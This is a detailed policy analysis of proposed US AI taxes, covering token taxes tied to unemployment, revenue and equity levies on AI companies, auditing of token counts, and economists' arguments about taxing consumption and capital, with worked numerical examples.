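The 2% and 3% rates apply when U-4, one of the Labor Department's measures of unemployment, is 5.0% or less. U-4 adds discouraged workers to the standard count of people who are looking for work. Discouraged workers want a job and have looked in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is nothing for them. They count in both halves of the fraction:

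U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) / (labor force + discouraged workers)

With a labor force of 170 million, 8 million unemployed people and 500,000 discouraged workers, the standard rate is 4.7% and U-4 is just under 5.0%. If another 100,000 workers lost their jobs, U-4 would pass the threshold.

When U-4 is above 5.0%, both tax rates rise according to formulas in the bill. The table shows the effect on the developer with $18 billion of tokens and $10 billion in sales. It uses illustrative increments of 1 point on the token rate and 1.5 points on the transaction rate for each additional percentage point of U-4.

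| U-4 | Token rate | Transaction rate | Token amount ($ million) | Transaction amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3.0% | 360 | 300 |
| 7% | 4% | 6.0% | 720 | 600 |
| 10% | 7% | 10.5% | 1,260 | 1,050 |

At 7% unemployment, the developer owes $720 million, twice as much as at 5%. The token amount still becomes the larger one when token value exceeds 1.5 times sales, because both rates grow in the same proportion. If each extra point of unemployment instead added 1 point to both rates, the rates at 7% unemployment would be 4% of token value and 5% of sales. The token amount would then be larger once token value exceeded 1.25 times sales, so more free use would be taxable in a weak job market than in a strong one.

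The tax rates would rise with unemployment even if AI didn't cause it. The standard unemployment rate reached 10% in 2009 after a financial crisis and passed 14% in April 2020 when the pandemic closed businesses. Under the illustrative formula, if U-4 reached 10% and the developer's business shrank by a fifth, the developer would still owe about $1 billion, nearly three times what it owed before the recession. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary emergency, which might help in a pandemic, but an ordinary recession probably would not qualify.

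U-4 can also miss harm that AI does cause. It doesn't change when someone loses a $90,000 job and takes one that pays $40,000, or when a company replaces full-time employees with part-time ones. H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 to study how AI affects work, including lower pay, fewer hours and more temporary jobs, but the tax rates would not depend on the results.

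The sponsors see the link to unemployment as a safeguard. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax "will raise little revenue." This is partly true, but companies would owe 2% or 3% even at full employment, and the amounts would grow with the industry. A recession unrelated to AI would also push up the rate, so the same sales would bring in more revenue. The better defense of the link is that people who lose their jobs in any recession need work, and the higher rate would help pay for it. Wyden's receipts tax, by contrast, would tend to raise less money in a recession.

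Congress could come closer to Booth's description by setting the lowest rate at zero and starting the tax only when unemployment rose. But the fund would then be empty when layoffs began, and Casar says he would rather prepare for a job crisis that never comes.

### The jobs program

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Casar modeled the agency on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. It would share the hiring with states, cities, tribes, schools, colleges and nonprofits, awarding them competitive grants to employ people in 17 areas of public interest, including child care, health care, housing, infrastructure and local news.

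A grant would have to create full-time jobs of at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. People would have to do most of the work, so an organization couldn't spend the money on AI. Up to 20% of the fund each year could go to existing job training programs. Casar compares training to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic and doubts it would be enough on its own.

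At 7% unemployment, the developer in the example pays $720 million. After 20% goes to training, the remaining $576 million would fund 8,000 jobs at $72,000 a year each, including benefits. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 7% would put about 3.4 million more people out of work. Hiring all of them would cost $245 billion a year, as much as 340 such developers would pay in tax. The program wouldn't need to hire everyone, but a higher tax rate alone doesn't ensure it could hire enough people to make up for the jobs lost.

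In May, Casar had pointed to the Universal Service Fund, which charges telephone providers to subsidize service for low-income households. The government adjusts the fee every quarter to raise the amount the program needs. If AI companies' sales fell, a similar fee would rise to keep the jobs program running. Under H.R. 10044, by contrast, falling sales would reduce the program's budget unless unemployment rose enough to offset them.

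### Collecting and auditing the tax

Irwin and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for checking token counts, in a paper previously titled *Token Taxes*. Their tax would be a percentage of what a developer charges for its tokens. It would apply only to AI companies above a certain revenue and would exempt business customers, unlike H.R. 10044.

They are worried that a developer will bill customers for one number of tokens and report a smaller one to the government. They would therefore make the cloud company that rents servers to the developer responsible for checking the figures, in three stages:

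1. **Checking the logs.** The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records of what ran on its servers. It doesn't look inside the model.
2. **Using a standard amount.** If the count can't be confirmed, the developer pays on the average number of tokens for that type of model. Norway taxes oil in a similar way, using an official price in place of the one that a company reports.
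3. **Inspecting the model.** If that also fails, outside auditors examine how the model generates its answers.

The first two stages are not yet reliable. A sentence can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and a developer can hide reasoning tokens or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and on secure areas of a chip that could confirm what the chip had processed. Until these work, they say, auditors would have to inspect models directly, which raises intellectual property concerns.

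Another weakness of the standard amount is that the heaviest users can underreport without standing out. Suppose the average for a model is 1,000 tokens per request, and a developer handles one billion requests at $3 per million tokens. If it reports only 400 tokens per request, auditors can raise its taxable value from $1.2 million to $3 million. But if its true average is 2,000 tokens, it can report 1,000 and look normal.

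Under H.R. 10044, most of these checks would matter only for tokens that nobody pays for. Sales of tokens produce invoices, and business customers keep copies because they deduct the cost from their own taxes. A free chatbot produces no invoices, so the government would need the server records. The cloud company's records would provide an independent check only if it didn't own the model. Google, for example, runs its own models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such companies, but each company would then be checking its own figures.

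They also list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem, because a business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no cloud company to report its usage. A registry of advanced chips could show which businesses own the hardware, but not how many tokens they process or whether they have cut staff.

### Would the tax remove the advantage of replacing workers?

The sponsors also want to offset the payroll tax that employers save when they automate a job. The Tax Foundation disputes that the tax code favors automation, since businesses can fully deduct wages. But businesses can normally deduct the cost of tokens in the same year too.

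Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. That rate is well above the starting rates in H.R. 10044 and slightly above the 7.65% payroll tax that employers owe on most wages.

A similar percentage doesn't produce a similar amount of tax, though, because AI usually has to be cheaper than the worker to be worth buying. An employer owes $6,120 in payroll tax on an $80,000 salary. If it can replace the worker with $20,000 of AI services, a 3% tax adds at most $600 and Weinberg's 10% adds $2,000. Matching the payroll tax would require a rate of about 31%. If the price of the same services fell to $5,000, a 10% tax would add only $500, and the employer would save $75,000 before tax. H.R. 10044 would reduce the tax advantage of automation, but in most cases employers would still choose based on the difference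 in price.

Weinberg also disagrees with Casar about when to decide how to spend the money. Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes keeping it in a protected fund for displaced workers until it is clearer which industries AI will affect and what help people need. This would avoid building a jobs program for the wrong people, but workers who lost their jobs early would have to wait. A later Congress could also change the law protecting the fund.

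### The sponsors' replies on growth and competition

Gordon and Patel point out that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses of AI alike. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to write spam. Many economists would prefer to let businesses use AI freely and tax the resulting profits. Casar replies that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI raises more money as its use grows. He adds that employers could lay people off long before AI companies become profitable. Both replies support taxing AI sales as a source of revenue, but neither addresses the lost productivity. Casar accepts that adoption may slow, but considers this partly an advantage because workers would have more time to adjust.

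The AI Daily Brief warns that American businesses would switch to foreign AI providers to avoid the tax. Asked about China, Casar answers that a country with mass unemployment would not be leading the world, but this doesn't address how quickly customers can change providers. Irwin and colleagues more practically propose taxing tokens where the customer is, whichever country the developer or its servers are in. An American business would then owe the same percentage on tokens from Beijing as on tokens from San Francisco. Collecting the tax would depend on foreign sellers registering with the IRS or on their American customers reporting what they buy.

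## Taxing AI companies' revenue or shares: the Schatz and Sanders plans

Senator Brian Schatz would tax AI companies on their revenue, and Senator Bernie Sanders would make them hand over half their shares. Neither plan bases what a company owes on its computing, but the Sanders plan uses computing to help decide which companies it covers.

### Schatz's tax on revenue

Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported on February 27 that Schatz was working on a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI company revenue, with a rate that rises with revenue. The money would pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments employ displaced workers. Schatz planned to introduce the bill within months, but as of early December he does not appear to have introduced it or announced any rates or brackets.

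Tax rates that rise with revenue would reward companies for splitting up, as a graduated electricity tax would, unless the law combined companies under common ownership. Suppose the rate were 1% on a company's first $1 billion of revenue, 2% on the next $9 billion and 4% on the rest. A company with $20 billion would owe $590 million, while two companies with $10 billion each would owe $380 million in total. The rate also wouldn't necessarily rise with profit. A large developer that is losing money could pay 4% on its revenue above $10 billion while a small, profitable one pays 1%.

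It is also unclear whether "AI company revenue" means all the revenue of a company that sells AI or only the AI part. If a company had $200 billion of revenue, $10 billion of it from AI, a flat 2% tax would come to $4 billion on all its revenue or $200 million on its AI revenue alone. The sales test in Casar's token bill counts only AI sales.

### What "non-deductible" adds

Schatz would not let companies deduct the tax from their taxable income, although they can normally deduct an excise tax. The table shows a company that has $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of costs and pays a 2% excise tax.

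| $ million | Deductible | Non-deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before both taxes | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Excise tax | 200 | 200 |
| Taxable income | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Income tax at 21% | 588 | 630 |
| Profit after both taxes | 2,212 | 2,170 |

Without the excise tax, the company would keep $2,370 million. The tax therefore costs the company $158 million if it is deductible and $200 million if it isn't. A deductible tax would need a rate of about 2.5% to cost the company $200 million.

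Like ending bonus depreciation, denying this deduction would mainly hurt profitable companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. An unprofitable developer would lose only the chance to deduct the tax from future profits.

The rule could also push prices up further. If its costs and sales volume stayed the same, the company in the table would have to raise prices by 2.0% to recover a deductible tax and by 2.6% to recover a non-deductible one. The second figure is higher because the company would owe income tax on the extra revenue with no deduction to offset it.

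Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation opposes special excise taxes on AI. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* argues that Congress should choose reforms that make sense however AI develops, rather than design taxes for "outlandish" scenarios. The reforms it suggests include taxing consumption more, improving unemployment insurance, and improving the tax treatment of worker training. Schatz answers that AI is already changing how people work and that Congress needs "to get ahead of it."

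The two agree that workers need better training and mainly disagree about who should pay for it. Muresianu reasonably objects that Schatz's tax would collect as much even if AI displaced nobody. Schatz is planning a second bill that would start a government-wide response only if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Tying the tax to the same condition would partly answer Muresianu's objection but would delay the money for retraining.

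A bill that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced in September would tax the largest technology companies on digital advertising revenue, on AI use and on "excess profits" from AI, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). A tax on excess profits would raise nothing from a developer that is losing money. Kelly would cover the fund's early years with $30 billion of federal money, which the fund would later repay.

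### Which companies would owe shares

Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business, counting companies under common control as one. The bill recognizes four kinds of AI business.

| AI business | What counts |
|---|---|
| Data centers | Sites used to develop or run AI models "at scale," or sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to one server rack |
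| Computing infrastructure | Chips, and products containing them, that will go into AI data centers or be used to train or run models at scale |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to work with some independence, for commercial or industrial purposes |

Like the chip tariff's definition, the power and cooling test doesn't depend on what the equipment is used for. Two of Nvidia's eight-chip servers in one rack draw more than 20 kilowatts. The test would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting.

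The bill measures training compute only in its threshold for AI services. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Researchers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters in a model (the numbers adjusted during training) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, while one with 50 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risk.

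A company with $200 million in AI sales could easily afford to meet the compute test of 10²⁵ operations. A chip that completes 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the practical speed of a recent AI chip, would need 2.8 million hours to perform that many. At $4 an hour, that costs about $11 million. In most cases, the sales test would therefore do more than the compute test to exclude small developers.

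Compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year, so if new methods halved the computing needed for an equally good model, it would presumably lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. Small models trained on a large model's answers are a harder problem. Such a model may need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the bill has no rule on whether the large model's training counts toward the small model's total.

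A developer below the compute threshold could still owe shares if it also ran a large data center, because the threshold applies only to AI services. The other categories extend well beyond chatbot companies, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* lists Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo among the companies that would owe shares. Businesses that buy large amounts of AI equipment or services would have to report what they bought and from whom, to help the Internal Revenue Service find sellers that owe shares.

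### Splitting up mixed companies

Google sells advertising as well as AI, so half of its shares would be worth far more than half of its AI business. Sanders's plan would require such companies to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days, under Federal Trade Commission supervision, so that the tax applies only to the AI company.

Splitting a company into two subsidiaries under a new holding company would not be enough. The AI company could not do any other business, invest in or lend to a non-AI business, or share officers or directors with one. No company with a non-AI business could own it, so Microsoft would also have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Read literally, this rule might even bar pension funds and investment firms from owning an AI company, because their business is managing money.

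Ninety days is very short for a separation of this kind. Google would have to decide which company owned its data centers, which employed its engineers, and what its search engine would pay for the AI models it uses. Google would also have a reason to put as little value as possible into the AI company, for example by leaving patents out of it or signing a long contract to buy its AI services at cost. The bill has no rule for dividing the assets or pricing these contracts.

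It is stricter about underpayment and moving abroad. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a 60% stake instead of 50%. If a foreign company bought an AI company and the AI company's former owners kept more than half of the combined business, that business would generally still count as American, unless the buyer had substantial business in its own country.

### A levy on old shares and new ones

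To pay the tax, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The government wouldn't need to know what the shares were worth, which avoids a major difficulty with taxing privately owned companies in cash.

Unlike a tax on revenue, a levy on existing shares doesn't make further sales less profitable. Suppose a developer can win a $100 million contract that would cost $98 million to fulfill. A 3% revenue tax would take $3 million, turning a $2 million profit into a $1 million loss. If the government already owned half the company, the contract would still make $2 million before income tax, and both the government and the other shareholders would want it. The company would also have less reason to raise its prices than under a revenue tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors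 who developed the framework Sanders used, therefore expect shareholders to bear most of the cost (*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*).

Korinek and Lockwood see the same advantage in public ownership. Public stakes can "capture AI-generated returns without distorting investment," according to *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of their work.

S. 4825 would also apply after the first levy. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. This would make it expensive to raise money from new investors. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first levy, is half owned by the government, and needs $10 billion for a data center. The table shows how much its existing private owners would gain or lose, depending on how much the data center adds to the value of the business and how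 the company pays for it.

| Value added by the data center | Gain or loss with new shares | Gain or loss with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | −$5 billion | $0 |
| $15 billion | −$2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| $30 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

In the second row, the company is worth $115 billion after selling shares. The government owns half, or $57.5 billion, and the new investors own the $10 billion they paid for. The existing private owners are left with $47.5 billion, down from $50 billion. For them to break even, an investment paid for with new shares would have to be worth twice its cost.

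Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, which is risky for an industry that may not earn back what it has spent. Paying employees in shares would also cost private owners twice as much as paying them the same amount in cash. Sanders needs some rule of this kind to keep the government's half from shrinking, but exempting shares sold to new investors at full price would do less damage.

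The levy would also keep falling on new companies. Suppose a startup is worth $4 billion when its AI sales approach $200 million a year. At $199 million it owes nothing, but at $201 million its owners lose half the company, worth $2 billion. Investors would consider this when deciding whether to back the startup.

Even established companies might worry that Congress would repeat the levy. Suppose an investor expects $100 put into an AI company to be worth $120 in a year. If there is a 20% chance of another 50% levy, the expected value drops to $108, which is no better than earning 8% elsewhere. A promise never to repeat the tax would help only if investors believed it.

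### What the public fund would pay out

The shares would go into a public fund. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Sanders estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country if Congress spent all of it on payments. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, gives the $1,000 as a yearly amount. Paying $1,000 a month, as in Reason's headline, would cost about $4 trillion a year, more than half the fund's value.

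Even the yearly amount would be hard to pay in cash. Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

The fund could raise more by selling shares. Under the bill, no payout may require a sale, but the bill does not forbid sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest regular sales and argue that these would not weaken the fund's influence, given the size of its stake. That seems doubtful, because if the fund sold 4% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in a company that issued no new shares would fall from a half to about a third in ten years.

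Reason adds that the $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, which the bill would probably reduce. That seems right, because buyers would pay less for shares in a company if raising money cost it so much.

### Who would control the companies

A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the government's shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Sanders said the commission could stop decisions that would lead to widespread job loss. With half the votes, it could at least block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. The commission might slow automation more than a small tax on revenue would, depending on who the commissioners were.

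Reason sees a contradiction here, because a fund that depends on dividends would tell companies to put other goals ahead of profit. Sanders would presumably accept smaller payments to save jobs, but the more the commission used its power, the less certain the $1,000 payments would be.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to government ownership itself. He argues, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, taxes them and may prosecute them. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources the government already owned or controlled. Sanders answers the second point in the bill's findings, which call AI a public resource because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations.

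On neutrality, Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare S. 4825 with the voluntary deals that President Trump and Sam Altman have discussed, in which companies would give the public a stake. They expect such deals to be secret and easy to undo, and to let companies buy lighter regulation. Under S. 4825, the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, no more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for cause. These rules would protect neutrality better than a private deal, but they don't remove the conflict DeHaven describes, because a safety rule that halved an AI company's value would also halve the value of the government's shares.

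## Taxing only sales to final consumers: the Korinek and Lockwood design

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would collect mainly from households, whereas most of the 2026 bills would collect from companies. While AI is replacing human work, they would tax what people buy for their own use, including AI services, and exempt what businesses buy. Taxes on computing hardware would become a main source of revenue only later, if AI systems ran themselves and used most of what the economy produced.

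In Peter Coy's summary of Lockwood's view, from a New York Times article excerpted on TaxProf Blog, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign would not. On the hypothetical server, the tax would apply only to the $60,000 of tokens that households buy.

### The two stages

The paper is about "transformative AI," meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work. Korinek and Lockwood ask what would happen to taxes if such machines arrived, which they don't treat as certain. In the first stage, wages shrink as a share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more data centers and power plants. The table shows the role of each kind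 of tax.

| | Taxes on labor | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1 | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Stage 2 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Labor taxes drop out because they cannot collect more than people earn. All levels of US government together collect about 25% of national output. If wages were 60% of output, a 42% tax on them would raise that much. If wages fell to 30% of output, the rate would have to be 83%, and people would work less. The most that a labor tax could raise, as a share of output, is:

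Maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here, s is labor's share of output and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and 9.5% when it is 10%. Wages might still rise in dollars if AI made the economy much larger, but the cost of supporting people without work would probably rise too. By comparison, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a 37.5% tax on all consumption could replace every current US tax.

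Unlike a tax on investment returns, a consumption tax also doesn't penalize saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 8% a year. With a 25% consumption tax, the $100 buys $80 of goods today. If they save it for a year, they have $108, which buys $86.40 of goods, or 8% more. A 25% tax on the return would leave them with $106, reducing their return to 6%.

The same tax also falls on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on savings people already hold. An AI investor with $1 million can buy only $800,000 of goods, but the same is true of a retiree who saved that amount from wages that were already taxed.

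Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn. One remedy in Korinek and Lockwood's article is to tax each person's income minus net saving, at rates that rise with that amount. A person who earns $200,000 and saves $50,000 would pay tax on $150,000. The government could also return some of the revenue in equal payments to everyone.

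### Why exempt business purchases?

The exemption rests on a theorem from Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 paper, *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. Under this theorem, a government that can set the best possible taxes on consumers should not also use taxes that make production less efficient, even if its main aim is to help the poor. Production is efficient when the economy could not make more of one thing without making less of another.

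Suppose an insurer can process a claim with $9 of AI or $10 of an employee's time. A 20% tax on AI raises the AI cost to $10.80, so the insurer uses the employee. Each claim now costs $1 more to process, and the tax raises nothing because the insurer has stopped buying AI. If the government taxes insurance policies instead, the insurer still uses AI because it is cheaper, and the government can share out part of the $1 saved.

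The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the best set of taxes left the economy producing less than it could. The government could then give everyone a small payment, and businesses could make the extra goods people wanted to buy. Everyone would be better off, so the original taxes could not have been the best.

Diamond and Mirrlees need several conditions for this result:

- The government can tax every consumer good at whatever rate it chooses.
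- Businesses are too small to influence market prices.
- Any profit beyond the normal return on investment goes to the government.

The United States meets none of these conditions fully. It has no general federal consumption tax, a few companies dominate the markets for AI chips and models, and shareholders keep most of the profits. Diamond and Mirrlees did not expect their result to hold if the government could tax only some goods. Their theorem is a good reason to prefer a consumption tax if Congress can pass one, but it doesn't prove that an input tax is worse than no new tax.

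Economists still use the result as a starting point. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026), in *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, derive it again for an economy in which one industry makes a material and another turns it into a final product, and find that the best policy does not tax sales of the material.

### How a tax on inputs builds up

A tax on business inputs can also grow as a product moves from one company to the next, which economists call cascading. Suppose a family pays for online tutoring that runs on AI, the government taxes every sale along the way at 5%, and each company passes the full tax on to its customer.

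| Sale | Value the seller adds | Price before this tax | Tax at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center to model developer | $100 | $100.00 | $5.00 |
| Developer to software company | $50 | $155.00 | $7.75 |
| Software company to tutoring company | $50 | $212.75 | $10.64 |
| Tutoring company to family | $100 | $323.39 | $16.17 |
| Total | $300 | | $39.56 |

The total tax is 13.2% of the $300 in value that the companies add, although the rate is 5%, because the later companies pay tax on computing that has already been taxed and on the earlier tax itself. If one company did everything from running the data center to teaching the child, it would owe 5% once, or $15.

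A tax charged only once doesn't compound. If parts make up half the price of a car, a 10% tariff on them adds 5% to the price. Albrecht, the chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, writes that a 10% tariff on imported car parts becomes an effective 30% tax on the finished car, and that a compute tax compounds in the same way. That would be true if the government taxed several sales in a row, in which case the tax in the table would reach 27.8% at a 10% rate.

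Cascading is therefore a stronger objection to passing several of the 2026 bills together than to passing any one of them. A 5% tax on the developer's sales alone would cost $7.50 in this example, or 2.5% of the price of the tutoring. But if Congress passed the Salinas, Wyden and Casar bills, it would tax the electricity, then the data center's receipts, then the tokens, and each tax could raise the base of the next.

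### Collecting from households

A value-added tax (VAT) avoids cascading by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. At a 5% rate, the data center charges the developer $5 of tax on its $100 sale and sends it to the government. The developer charges $7.50 on its $150 sale, subtracts the $5 shown on the data center's invoice and sends in $2.50. The software company also sends in $2.50, and the tutoring company sends in $5. The government receives $15 in total, which equals the tax the family pays on its $300 bill.

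The invoices also help to enforce the tax. The developer wants one from the data center so it can subtract the $5, and that invoice gives the government a record of the data center's sale. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government. The United States doesn't, but most states have retail sales taxes, which aim to tax only the last sale. Under a sales tax, the seller has to know at the time of sale whether the customer is a business, while under a VAT it can charge everyone, and businesses prove their status when they claim the money back.

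AI makes it harder to separate consumers from businesses because the same subscription can serve both purposes. A freelance designer might use a chatbot both for client work and to plan a holiday. On a $20 monthly plan, a 5% tax is $1, so few people would bother to claim falsely that they are a business. On a $200 plan with a 37.5% tax, the same claim would save $75 a month. An employee could also write a love letter on a company account without anyone paying tax on it.

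A tax on household purchases would also miss free chatbots funded by advertising, because the household buys nothing and the advertiser's purchase is a business input. Casar's token tax would try to put a value on the free tokens these chatbots produce.

Like the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, this tax would depend on where the customer is, so foreign and American developers would face the same rate. Finding the foreign developers that owe it would be harder. A foreign developer would have to register, work out which of its customers live in the United States and send in the tax. Private customers have no reason to report a seller that doesn't register, because they have no refund to claim. Governments could ask app stores or payment companies to collect the tax instead. Korinek and Lockwood want countries to coordinate their rules so that two governments don't tax the same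 sale and sellers can't escape tax altogether.

A tax on sales to American households also wouldn't depend on where the data center was, so a developer couldn't reduce it by moving its servers. Albrecht warns that an American compute tax, by contrast, would push the training of AI models to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else power is cheap and taxes are lower.

### A new AI tax or a broader old one?

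Economists who agree on taxing consumption disagree about whether to tax AI separately. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government that he was open to a token tax. Sean Bray, vice president of global tax policy at the Tax Foundation, told the publication that any excise tax on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness, and that sellers would pass it on to consumers. Bray would rather extend existing VATs to digital services they don't yet cover.

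A special tax on AI services would be hard to apply to the tutoring company, which buys AI tax-free because it is a business and then sells lessons to a family. The government would have to decide whether a lesson that a model wrote and a person delivered counts as AI. If the lesson didn't count, the family would pay no AI tax on it, but would pay the tax if it bought the same help directly from a chatbot. A general consumption tax covers the lesson either way. Albrecht makes a similar argument for broad taxes, which don't depend on whether a person or a machine did the work.

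Korinek and Lockwood's own paper partly supports Bray. They advise governments today to tax most consumer goods at the same rate, because different rates distort what people buy and are costly to administer. The case for different rates grows in the first stage, as the effect of taxes on working hours matters less and evasion matters more. They suggest that governments might then tax digital services that are easy to monitor more heavily than goods that people can sell on a black market. By this reasoning, Bray is probably right about countries that already have a VAT, at least until AI has displaced many more workers.

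The United States has no federal VAT to broaden, and Bloomberg Government reports that an additional consumption tax would be politically unpopular. Lockwood says Congress could exempt some income groups but admits that this, too, has little political chance. Some politicians want to tax business customers instead. A spokesperson for Tom Steyer's campaign said his token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers."

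### The case against taxing compute as capital

A government that didn't tax business purchases of AI services could still tax the chips and data centers used to provide them. Albrecht calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance, partly because this hardware is capital, meaning equipment that people build by saving and investing.

The classic argument against taxing capital comes from papers by Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986, who concluded that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. In Judd's main model, this is true even if the government cares only about workers, who own no capital. One common explanation is that the tax compounds, so it penalizes people more the longer they wait to spend. A 25% tax on an 8% return leaves a saver with 17% less after ten years and 43% less after thirty.

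Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, show that the zero result doesn't follow even in the original models. Judd's proof assumed that the economy would settle into a steady state in which everyone still consumed. Whether it does depends on how capital owners react to news of future taxes. If they are reluctant to let their spending fall later, they save more now. A government that cares about workers can then announce taxes that rise over time, because the extra saving raises wages in the meantime. In that case, the best long-run tax is well above zero.

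If capital owners are more willing to shift their spending between years, the tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries. The tax rates in the paper apply to wealth rather than the income from it, so a 1% tax on wealth that earns 4% takes a quarter of the return. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, likewise traces Judd's result to an assumption about how saving responds to taxes, and calls the alternative assumption equally plausible.

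This weakens Albrecht's use of the zero result more than it weakens the case for a consumption tax. Straub and Werning study models in which the government can't tax consumption. In Korinek and Lockwood's model it can, and replacing any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax can make some people better off and nobody worse off. But they also find that if the government can't raise the consumption tax high enough, it should tax capital somewhat to reduce inequality. Under their model, a compute tax may therefore be justified in the first stage if a country's legislature won't pass a large consumption tax.

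Albrecht goes further and asks whether governments should subsidize compute. A company that makes chips may learn things that help its competitors, and cheap computing may lead to inventions that neither the chipmaker nor its customers expected. Since neither would receive the full benefit, they might invest too little. Albrecht doesn't recommend a subsidy, because nobody knows how large these benefits are, but argues that the reasoning usually used to justify taxes on harmful activities could support subsidizing compute.

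### Trammell and Patel's case for taxing capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI would change the answer. In the past, machines needed workers to run them, so as the rich built up more capital, wages rose and the return on each machine fell. This limited inequality. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, that limit disappears.

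Almost all income would then go to people who owned capital, and the largest fortunes would grow fastest, because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that other investors can't. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest recorded for income in any country is 0.63. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to 0.95. They also think only a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, could prevent extreme inequality.

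Korinek and Lockwood accept that the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, since growth would depend on how fast capital accumulated. Owners could also move their capital abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax increase in the first by putting all new investment in the second. With a 5% return, it takes about a decade for the second country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. With a 100% return, it takes less than a year.

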